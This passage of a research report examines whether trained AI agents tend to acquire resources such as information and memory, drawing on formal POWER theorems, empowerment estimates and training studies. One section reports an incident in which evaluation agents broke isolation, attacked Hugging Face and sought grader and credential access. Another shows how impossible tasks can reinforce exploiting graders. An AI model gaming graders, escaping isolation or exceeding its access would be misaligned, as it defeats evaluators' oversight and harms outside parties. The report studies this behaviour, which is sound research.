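One group of eight attempts is weak evidence. If searching made no difference and four of the eight attempts succeeded by luck, at least three of the successes would fall among the four searchers 24% of the time. At least three would fall among the four non-searchers equally often, so these errors cancel out over many groups. Averaging doesn't remove another problem with records of finished attempts, which is that agents may search more when a task is hard. Searching would then be correlated with failure even where it helps. A researcher can avoid this problem by running the same tasks again without the resource.

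### Averaging over possible goals

These measures require a list of tasks. Much of the theory of instrumental convergence is about agents whose goals nobody knows, so it has to average over possible goals instead. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known way to do this.

They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function *R* gives each state a number and represents a goal. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The optimal value *V*<sub>*</sub>(*s*) is the total discounted reward that a perfect agent would expect to collect starting from state *s*. The power of a state, which they write in capitals, is

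POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average over reward functions of [*V*<sub>*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can stay in its present state but must return immediately after each visit to the other, its POWER is about 0.58 when *γ* is close to 1. POWER depends on how far ahead the agent plans as well as on which states it can reach.

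POWER is closely related to average gain. If acquiring a resource moves the agent from one state to another, the difference in POWER between the two states is the average improvement in the agent's prospects over all the goals considered.

The theorems concern which actions are optimal for most goals. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards among the states count for the claim as against it.

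For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down, in room A or in room B, and each outcome gets a different one of the rewards 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore avoids shutdown in those four, although nothing in the setup makes shutdown bad.

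Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If one state's possible futures include a relabeled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, actions that keep more futures open are also optimal for most reward functions. They also prove that an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward tends to end up where more long-run outcomes are available, and therefore tends to avoid a shutdown state it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, because survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, compared with a single final screen after death.

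The proofs cover optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behavior is rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

Even a perfect agent may have reason not to seek POWER. In one small world that Turner and colleagues built, going north led to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast led to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet northeast was optimal with probability 2/3. The northern state offered everything the northeastern one did and more, but for most goals going there was a detour.

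They also define a version of POWER for imperfect agents, which counts only what the agent knows how to do. Suppose a world has five possible final states and the agent knows how to reach only three of them. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, while a perfect agent's would be 5/6. Access to a database likewise adds little to the power of an agent that can't write a query.

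### Objections to the general theory

Shuffling rewards treats every assignment of rewards as equally relevant. Thorstad objects that this reveals little about how any actual agent will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. That doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way, and adding more possible crimes doesn't make it more likely. Estimating how likely an agent is to have particular values requires knowing something about how it learns and what it learned from.

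Thorstad also shows that the theorems depend heavily on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a developer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. One could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

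Gallow instead imagines an agent with random desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one per day, and can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. Gallow also finds biases toward actions that leave less to chance and toward keeping one's present desires. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not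 require an agent to preserve its goals.

None of these biases is a general tendency to acquire resources or even to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the bias favors it. The example depends on treating all plans as equally attractive, which few people would accept for an actual agent. Gallow has replied to critics that the distribution of desires is the right place to object, but that anyone who objects to it should say which distribution to use instead.

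Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis but proves it has a limit. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. After some idealization, having free information is such a position, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Having more money, energy or compute may be one too, if these resources help with every goal. But most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may not be possible to say in general which option confers more power.

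Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option Y lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Tarsney compares agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please:

| Agent | Expected value of X | Expected value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
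| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers X because it protects against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers Y because it gives the best chance of the one good outcome. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options can predict the choice for every distribution of goals that treats outcomes evenhandedly. One generally has to specify the distribution to say how much more likely an agent is to choose power.

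### What a known set of tasks settles

A training set provides a distribution over goals. Its graders specify which outcomes count as success, the training schedule fixes how often each task appears, and the environments determine what the agent can do and what it must give up to do so. One can then rank every resource by average gain without assuming that all goals are equally likely. One can also read from the graders how easily the agent's goals are satisfied, instead of guessing.

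It also makes the Dreamland problem less serious. Adding a thousand near-copies of one terminal task changes the breadth of every resource that the task requires, but this reflects a real change in training, which now reinforces that task's solution more often. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different difficulty, which is that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a graded task, a workable answer is that it means raising the chance of a passing score.

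The ranking is valid only for one mix of tasks. Suppose money raised the chance of success by 0.5 in business simulations and did nothing elsewhere, while notes raised it by 0.03 everywhere. Money would have the higher average gain only if business simulations made up more than 6% of training. Since the leading laboratories don't publish their task mixes, outsiders can often estimate the gain within a family of tasks but not the overall average.

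Knowing the mix of training tasks is also not enough to predict which resources the trained agent will seek. Average gain measures how much a resource would help with those tasks, which is what Thorstad calls Goal Realization. The gain from seeking the resource comes closer to Goal Pursuit, but an agent may still decline a useful resource because it has learned to respect permissions, or take a useless one out of habit.

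### Empowerment

Unlike average gain and POWER, empowerment doesn't require a set of goals to average over. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions determine which states it reaches later. In its original form, it is the most information that the agent's actions could carry about its later state. When the outcomes of actions are deterministic, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment.

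Turner and colleagues criticize this measure because it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look. It can also give two states the same score even when one lets the agent choose its near and distant futures independently and the other ties them together.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the influence of the actions that an agent actually takes. For a state *s*, an action *a* and a later state *s′*, their effective empowerment is the average of

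log<sub>2</sub> [ *P*(*s′* given *s* and *a*) / *P*(*s′* given *s*) ]

where *s′* is a random number of steps ahead, with nearby steps more likely. Suppose an agent presses each of two buttons half the time. If they open different pages, knowing which button it pressed doubles the probability of the page that follows, and empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If both open the same page, it is zero. It is also zero if the agent always presses the same button in a given state, however much depends on that button. Effective empowerment, like GRPO, needs the agent's choices to vary.

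One can't calculate these probabilities by counting when the states are web pages or messages, because the same situation can appear in countless wordings. Song and colleagues therefore built an estimator called EELMA, which works as follows:

1. It takes records of many attempts and picks out triples of a current observation, the action that followed and a later observation.
2. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
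3. One score measures how well the later observation fits the current one. Another measures how well it fits the current observation and the action together. EELMA learns both scores by telling real later observations apart from ones taken from other attempts.
4. EELMA subtracts the score without the action from the score with it. The average difference approximates effective empowerment.

EELMA's estimates are approximate and can be slightly negative, although true empowerment is never negative. In small text games where Song and colleagues could compute the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). Rewording the observations hardly affected EELMA's estimates but caused large errors in direct counting.

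They then compared empowerment with success on two benchmarks. In one of them, WebArena, agents carry out tasks on websites that imitate real ones. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites. On three of them, a coding platform, a forum and a shop's administration pages, models with more empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Empowerment and reward showed no such relationship on the fourth, where agents shopped as customers. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents there were limited by their ability to reason about prices rather than their ability to navigate the site.

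The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and the models with higher scores also earned higher rewards. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool call, which produced many kinds of error message, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

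Something similar happened on the WebArena forum, where Qwen left the test site for real websites such as Reddit in 40% of its attempts. It had a lot of influence over what it saw next but did poorly on the tasks. Empowerment can therefore be high even when an agent is wandering or failing, so it can't be used to measure usefulness.

Empowerment also correlates less strongly with reward overall than in the best results. The correlation was 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and site in WebArena, and 0.71 across the six combinations in τ-bench. Both correlations were higher than those for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but with so few data points neither would be statistically significant by a standard test.

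The study most relevant to resource seeking tested whether agents could log in. WebArena normally logs the agent in to the shop's administration site automatically. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in before it could start its assigned task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

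EELMA's estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Most of the reliable difference came from the password, with 0.154 bits for valid passwords and −0.112 for invalid ones. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 22 invalid entries. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in, and EELMA had no information about the tasks' goals, yet the estimate rose when the agent gained access to much more of the site.

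Song and colleagues present this as a way to detect power-seeking. But the agent needed the login for its task, so the study shows that EELMA can detect a gain in access, not that the agent sought more access than it needed. The experiment also illustrates the difference between having a resource and getting it. The agent needed the login in both versions of the site, but had to look for it only in the modified version. If the researchers had trained agents on both versions, only the modified one could have directly reinforced searching for passwords.

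### Questions to ask about each resource

No one has measured the gain for all six resources across all eight families of task. The available evidence can still answer four narrower questions about each resource:

- In which task families does it help? The best evidence comes from experiments that remove the resource and measure the drop in success. Where there are none, a task's description may show that it is impossible without the resource.
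- Does the environment supply it, or does the agent have to seek it? Descriptions of environments usually answer this, since they list the files, tools and accounts that an agent has at the start.
- Does training reward or penalize seeking it? This depends on whether attempts differ in how much they seek, on the cost in turns or tokens, and on whether the grader checks for forbidden actions.
- What kind of evidence supports the answer? An ablation (an experiment that removes something) measures a gain directly, but only for one model and one set of tasks. Records of attempts show how often agents seek a resource, though not whether it caused their success. An incident shows that an agent can go after a resource but, without a count of the occasions on which agents did not, gives no rate.

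## How often does gathering information help?

Nearly every agentic task requires some information, but the environment often supplies the most valuable part. For example, a coding agent usually starts with a bug report and only has to find the faulty code. How often gathering information helps therefore depends on what the agent doesn't already know.

Information about the task includes files, documentation, search results and a user's answers to the agent's questions. (Notes that an agent writes for later use are a separate resource.) Information about the environment's limits covers what the tools can do, how many turns remain and which actions will fail. Information about scoring covers what the grader checks. It needs to be considered separately because it can raise an agent's reward without improving its work.

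### What task information is worth

The most direct measurement comes from coding. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents whole repositories containing many bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as they could. For 20 of these repositories, with 684 bugs in total, it varied how much the prompt revealed. The table shows the share of bugs that two OpenAI models fixed.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
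|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| File names and line numbers | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Original bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |

Bug reports, which described what was wrong, helped far more than line numbers, which showed where. For Sol, the gain from the reports was about 0.7. The gain from line numbers was 0.14 on their own but only 0.03 when Sol already had the reports.

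Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that an agent could in principle recognize from the repository alone, but the agents seldom recognized them. After 140 actions, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed changing and completely fixed 1.7% of them. Ordinary bug-repair training puts the bug report in the prompt, so it can reinforce finding the relevant code but doesn't directly reinforce discovering what is broken.

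Finding the code can be hard too. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearranged the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public repositories, without changing what the programs did. For example, they renamed the faulty file and moved constants into separate files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, even though the agents opened 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8. In a related task, an agent had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 succeeded 11% of the time on its own and 82% with a short summary of how the repository was organized.

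### How much agents read and search

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions agents took in 143,209 attempts to repair real software. When they compared recent Claude and GPT models on 110 shared tasks, reading files made up 23–32% of actions and changing files made up 11–20%. The reading figures exclude searches and directory listings.

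*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) measured how agents divided their tool calls, though its tasks used small artificial programs. Gathering information took 47% of calls: 22% for reading, 14% for analyzing the code's structure or behavior, and 11% for searching. Editing took 36%. The agents did 69% of their reading before the first edit.

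The share is larger when measured in tokens, because a short command can return a long file. According to *SWE-Pruner* (2026), inspecting files and directories accounted for 76% of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), where agents build software from a specification, reading code became the main activity as tasks got harder.

The share of tasks in which an agent looks anything up is more relevant to how broadly useful gathering information is. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents with an optional code-lookup tool used it in 74–97.5% of tasks, depending on the agent and benchmark. The agents could also read files with ordinary commands, so they probably read some code in a higher share of tasks.

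Much of this reading may be unnecessary. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that three coding agents inspected 8 to 12 times more files than they needed to. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it solved. In the bug hunt by Lieret and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 read an average of 159 files per repository and fixed 1.3% of the bugs, while GPT-5.6 Terra read 49 and fixed 1.5%. Agents also tend to read more at higher effort settings. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's setting from lowest to highest, it took 23 more actions per task, more than half of them for exploring and reading.

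*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) notes that fixed pipelines in which the model never explores the repository can do as well as agents. These pipelines still have to give the model the relevant code, so the model needs the information but doesn't always have to look for it.

Balepur and colleagues found that attempts on SWE-bench Verified that involved more reading and analysis were slightly less likely to succeed (a correlation of −0.20), probably because hard tasks require more of both.

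### Does training make agents search more?

Search agents provide the best evidence of how reinforcement learning changes information gathering. In *Search-R1* (2025), by Jin, Zeng and colleagues, the model could write a query at any point in its reasoning, read the results and search again. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the correct one. Across seven sets of questions, a trained model with 7 billion parameters did 41% better than other methods, and one with 3 billion did 20% better. The other methods used the same search engine, so these gains reflect learning to search well more than having a search engine.

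The questions needed only a few searches. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) retrained Search-R1 under various settings, and the resulting agents averaged between 1.7 and 3.0 searches per question. Later systems tackle questions that require far more, and training is reported to increase searching in some of them and reduce it in others. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which both describe agents that answer questions about images, report a rise. *REDSearcher* (2026) and *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) report a fall on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, or on its Chinese counterpart.

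| Work | Average per question, before or early in training, then after or late | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2.27 steps, then 4.28 | 54.6% accuracy after training, against 51.9% for GPT-5 with the same tools |
| *VGR-Searcher* | 143 tool calls, then 175 | reward rose from 0.43 to 0.60 |
| *REDSearcher* | 101 tool calls, then 90 | BrowseComp score rose from 39.4 to 42.1 |
| *QuarkMedSearch* (correct answers only) | 28 rounds of tool calls, then 24, on one benchmark; 40, then 37, on the other | accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points |

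How much each model searched at the start explains part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues began with a model that hardly searched, so it had a lot to gain from searching more. The REDSearcher and QuarkMedSearch models had already learned to search at length by imitating recorded episodes, and reinforcement learning then removed some of the searches they didn't need. In *SearchArt* (2026), tool calls similarly dropped sharply early in training, then leveled off while the reward kept rising. But VGR-Searcher already made 143 calls per question early on and still increased that number, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

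How often gathering information helps also depends on the reward. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of distinct queries rose to more than six per question under its proposed training method but fell under two earlier methods. *ProMSA* (2026) subtracts reward for tool calls, so its agent has to weigh the penalty for each search against what it might learn.

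Even without such a penalty, searching can use up an agent's turns or context before it answers, and VGR-Searcher's training gave a reward of zero when that happened. In 34% of its training episodes, the system had to begin the final answer for the model. A search that finds nothing useful also gives the agent more text to misread.

These drawbacks affect whether gathering information could become a goal in itself. An agent can learn to gather no information from few tasks, but it can learn restraint from a single task, because the first few searches may be essential and the next ten useless. If attempts that stop in time succeed more often, training reinforces stopping. The falling search counts suggest that this happens, at least where long searches have serious drawbacks. In many coding tasks, reading another file has almost no drawback, so training reinforces stopping less, which is consistent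 with the over-reading seen in coding agents.

Gathering information can't help on some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions without tools. These tasks can't teach a model not to search, though, because it has no way to search. In search training, by contrast, gathering information usually helps. Peng and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer from general knowledge or with a single web query, which guaranteed that most of the remaining questions would reward several steps of research.

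### Scoring and the environment's limits

Every training task has a grader, so knowing what the grader checks could help an agent with almost any task it sometimes fails. This knowledge is often harmless. In a coding task, the agent can learn from the public tests what the program should do, and a program that passes them is usually better. It becomes a problem when the agent learns of a check it can pass without doing the work, because its reward then rises without the work improving.

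Developers usually hide their graders, so looking for them is a poor use of turns. Suppose knowing the grader would raise an agent's chance of passing by 0.5, but an agent that looks for the grader finds it only 2% of the time, and the turns spent looking lower its chance of passing by 0.02. By the formula for the gain from seeking, looking changes the chance of passing by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.02 = −0.01. If the task is impossible, however, the agent can't pass honestly anyway, so even a small chance of fooling the grader is worth pursuing.

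A model normally learns nothing from an impossible task. But if one attempt in eight passes by exploiting the grader, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each success in the web-service example. Broken tasks can therefore strongly reinforce an interest in scoring, even if they are rare.

Agents may go to great lengths to learn how they are scored. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation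 was scored, rather than finding the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their results.

METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
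- 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure.

The primary motive was understanding the evaluator for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely and warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, 97 out of 100 is a large enough majority that it would remain one even if a fair number of the classifications were wrong.

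The incident gives only a rough idea of how common this behavior is. The agents that communicated were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but many of the others may never have discovered that they could. METR also did not investigate how the behavior arose in training. Reinforcement learning plausibly contributed, since in the experiments on OpenAI's o3 model, behavior depended more on beliefs about graders as training went on.

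There is much less evidence on how often it helps to learn the environment's limits. Neither Badertdinov and Golubev nor Balepur and colleagues have a category for actions that test what an environment allows. Agents also learn a good deal about the limits from commands that fail. Reading documentation can reveal what a tool will accept, and one study found that an agent trained on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, came to read documentation more often. In the July incident, agents kept records of when their environments were reset and tried to predict the next reset, mostly without success. Knowing the limits is most useful in long tasks, where an unexpected reset or an exhausted budget can destroy a lot of work.

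### The estimate

The table gives a rough estimate of how often gathering task information raises the chance of success. A task counts if the agent has to take at least one step to get the information, even just opening a file in its own container.

| Family | What the agent usually has to find out | Share of tasks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | where the fault is and what depends on it | 90–100% | experiments that add or hide information; records of attempts |
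| Terminal work | the system's current state | 90–100% | task descriptions |
| Web and computer use | what the pages contain | 90–100% | task descriptions |
| Customer service | the order's details and what the customer wants | 90–100% | task descriptions |
| Search and research | most of the facts behind the answer | nearly 100% | how developers select questions; training studies |
| Office workflows | the contents of documents and records | 80–100% | task descriptions |
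| Machine-learning engineering | the results of trial runs | 80–100% | few task descriptions |
| Business simulation | prices, stock and demand | 90–100% | one benchmark's description |

Gathering task information probably helps in at least 90% of agentic tasks. The mix of task families is unknown, but this hardly affects the figure because the estimate is high in every family. The evidence is strong for coding and search, which have the largest published task counts. For the other families, the estimate rests on what the tasks logically require. The share would be lower across all reinforcement learning, which includes many questions that a model answers without tools.

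The other estimates are little better than guesses. Finding out about the environment's limits might help in 20–50% of tasks, mostly long ones. Knowing how the work is scored would help in most tasks, but an agent can probably discover something useful about a hidden grader in fewer than 5% of them. That figure could be much higher in a collection with many broken tasks or exposed graders.

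## How often do stored notes and memory help?

An agent may find a crucial fact early in a task and no longer have it a hundred steps later. A language model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum size, and every command the agent runs and every result it reads takes up more of that window. The model's weights don't change during an episode, so the agent loses anything that drops out of the context unless it or the software around it has stored a copy elsewhere.

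When the context window is nearly full, the software can end the episode, delete old tool results, or replace most of the history with a summary (called compaction). An agent with access to files can also save notes and read them later.

Such notes are used within a single episode. Cross-episode memory lets an agent recall a customer's new address the following week or reuse a lesson about how a tool behaves. Training reinforces writing a note if the agent reads it later in the same episode and succeeds because of it. If the note helps only in a later episode, training doesn't reinforce writing it unless the developer links the episodes and passes the later reward back. Ordinary GRPO doesn't do this, because one attempt can't build on another's notes.

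### How often the window fills up

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The context was compacted at least once in 9.7% of sessions. The rate was 4.5% for Claude Code and 18.4% for Codex, which has a shorter context window. The share of requests that needed compaction was lower, because some sessions contained many requests.

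Context windows are often smaller in training, because long contexts take a lot of compute to process. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a 64,000-token window, and the agent needed about one summary per task on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a window of about 30,000 tokens, and 65% of its test episodes included at least one context reset, though some resets came at fixed points in the task. The average K2-Horizon search episode, at 62,000 tokens, would overflow the smaller window and barely fit in the larger one. How often notes help therefore depends on the window size the developer chooses as well as on the task.

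Clearing out the context can also help before it is full, since old search results and abandoned ideas may distract the model. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to decide when to compact its context. The agent improved even with a 256,000-token window that never overflowed, though part of the gain may have come from the coding practice it got during the same training.

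### Training a model to write its own memory

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained models to answer questions about documents far longer than their window of about 8,000 tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. Software splits the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the question, its current memory (1,024 tokens of ordinary text) and the next chunk.
3. It writes a new memory, which completely replaces the old one.
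4. After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the memory.
5. A program scores the answer 1 or 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote, including every earlier memory.

A 60,000-token document takes 12 memory updates. This algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so if two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. An attempt that drops a crucial name from its third memory will probably fail, and training then makes all 12 of its memories less likely, including any that were fine.

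The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter model with the model it started from, which read each document without a separate memory.

| Document length in tokens | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with trained memory |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 52% | 81% |
| 56,000 | 45% | 80% |
| 112,000 | 33% | 80% |
| 896,000 | 2% | 74% |
| 3.5 million | – | 72% |

Memory was barely needed at 7,000 tokens, so the 29-point gap there probably came from other benefits of training. At 896,000 tokens the gap was 73 points, and memory must account for much of the increase.

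The software makes the model write a memory after every chunk. Since this happens in every attempt, comparing attempts reinforces writing useful memories, but not the decision to write them. The same is true of *MEM1* (2025), whose prompt instructs a search agent to update a cumulative summary at each step.

With most compaction, the model also can't choose whether to summarize. In Li and colleagues' method, the software prompts the model for a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window, then restarts the agent with that summary and its last two turns. Training reinforces both the summary and the coding based on the final task score, with less credit for text written long before the end. The summary gets no separate score for quality. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with a context window of 80,000 tokens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of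 difficult command-line tasks.

| Setup | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| Compaction, no further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained with compaction, but without reinforcing summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained with compaction, reinforcing summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Compaction alone added 2 to 3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. But when compaction was switched on for a smaller model trained without it, the model's SWE-bench score fell from 52.5% to 48.2%. In another experiment, changing only the model that wrote the coding agent's summaries moved the agent's score between 49.0% and 55.5%.

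Commercial developers use similar training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush at the coding company Cursor, reports that training their model to summarize its own work halved the error from compaction compared with a carefully written summary prompt. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompt produced summaries of more than 5,000. In one test, the model worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000.

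Bad summaries can affect training. *T1* (2026) describes a training run for terminal agents in which 98.3% of full summaries failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a case in which a coding agent chose and confirmed an approach, lost its reasoning in the first compaction, and then concluded that the approach was impossible.

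### When the agent has to choose

Luo and colleagues left some of the note-keeping up to the agent in shopping, coding, web research and machine-learning engineering tasks. Before clearing the context, the software asked the agent to write one "continuation" file, but any other notes were optional. The reward depended mostly on how well the agent did the task, though some environments gave small penalties for failing to write the requested file.

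The agent saved a fact in an optional file, read it back later and used it in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 17.4% of test tasks before training and 54.4% after. A model trained with only the continuation file reached 41.8%, so the optional notes added about 13 percentage points.

To test whether the contents of the notes mattered, the team stopped the trained agent just after its first context reset and erased what it had saved. Success fell by 14.1 points on average and by 29.4 in shopping. Replacing the notes with notes from another task lowered success by 11.5 points. The drop was probably largest in shopping because the software cleared the browser between purchases, leaving few other traces of what the customer wanted. In coding and machine learning, the agent can also see its progress from the unfinished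 work. One agent saved a continuation file with all the blanks unfilled, but found its half-written program on disk, fixed a bug and submitted a valid result.

Reinforcement also depends on what the model already tends to do. In the same environments, Luo and colleagues trained another copy of the model to use six special memory tools instead of ordinary files. It tried the tools in 53 of 261,941 responses and never stored a fact, retrieved it and used it. With a different training recipe that also rewarded use of the tools, it completed all three steps in 14.1% of episodes.

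Deployed software varies in how much control over memory it gives the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, reports that the model in Cline can request compaction, though the software also triggers it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, edit and delete files that persist between sessions. In Anthropic's internal tests on search tasks, automatically deleting old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%, so the notes contributed only about a quarter of the gain.

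Some developers directly reward agents for how they manage memory. In *DeltaMem* (2026), 80% of the reward depends on whether the stored memory ends up in the right state, and none depends on whether it helps with a later task. *Fine-Mem* (2026) adds a reward for individual memory operations, based on questions about each chunk of text. These agents are specialized memory managers, but they are a real example of rewarding a means, the error that Marklund and colleagues analyzed. A general-purpose agent trained with the same reward could learn to keep good records whether or not anyone used them.

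### Memory that lasts across episodes

Methods for training cross-episode memory have to connect a note to a later reward. *Memory-R1* (2025) trains a memory manager that adds, changes, deletes or keeps entries as a conversation continues across sessions. According to *MMLA* (2026), the manager is rewarded when a separate model uses the updated memory to answer a question correctly.

How much such memory helps depends on whether the earlier episodes contain anything the agent can't find again. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this with short series of customer-support, IT and personal-assistant tasks. For example, a user might agree on a refund amount in one episode and ask for the refund in another. Without memory, the agent never completed tasks that depended on an earlier fact, while with memory it completed 55–100% of the simplest ones. On tasks that needed no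 earlier fact, it already succeeded 83–100% of the time without memory. The complete failure without memory follows from the design, which made the earlier fact available nowhere else. In a training mix, the average gain would depend on how many tasks need facts available only from earlier episodes.

When a fact had changed, a system that searched past transcripts often returned the old and new values together. Even when the current value was among the results, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 episodes. One memory system's success rate fell by 25 points when 30% of records were deliberately made outdated.

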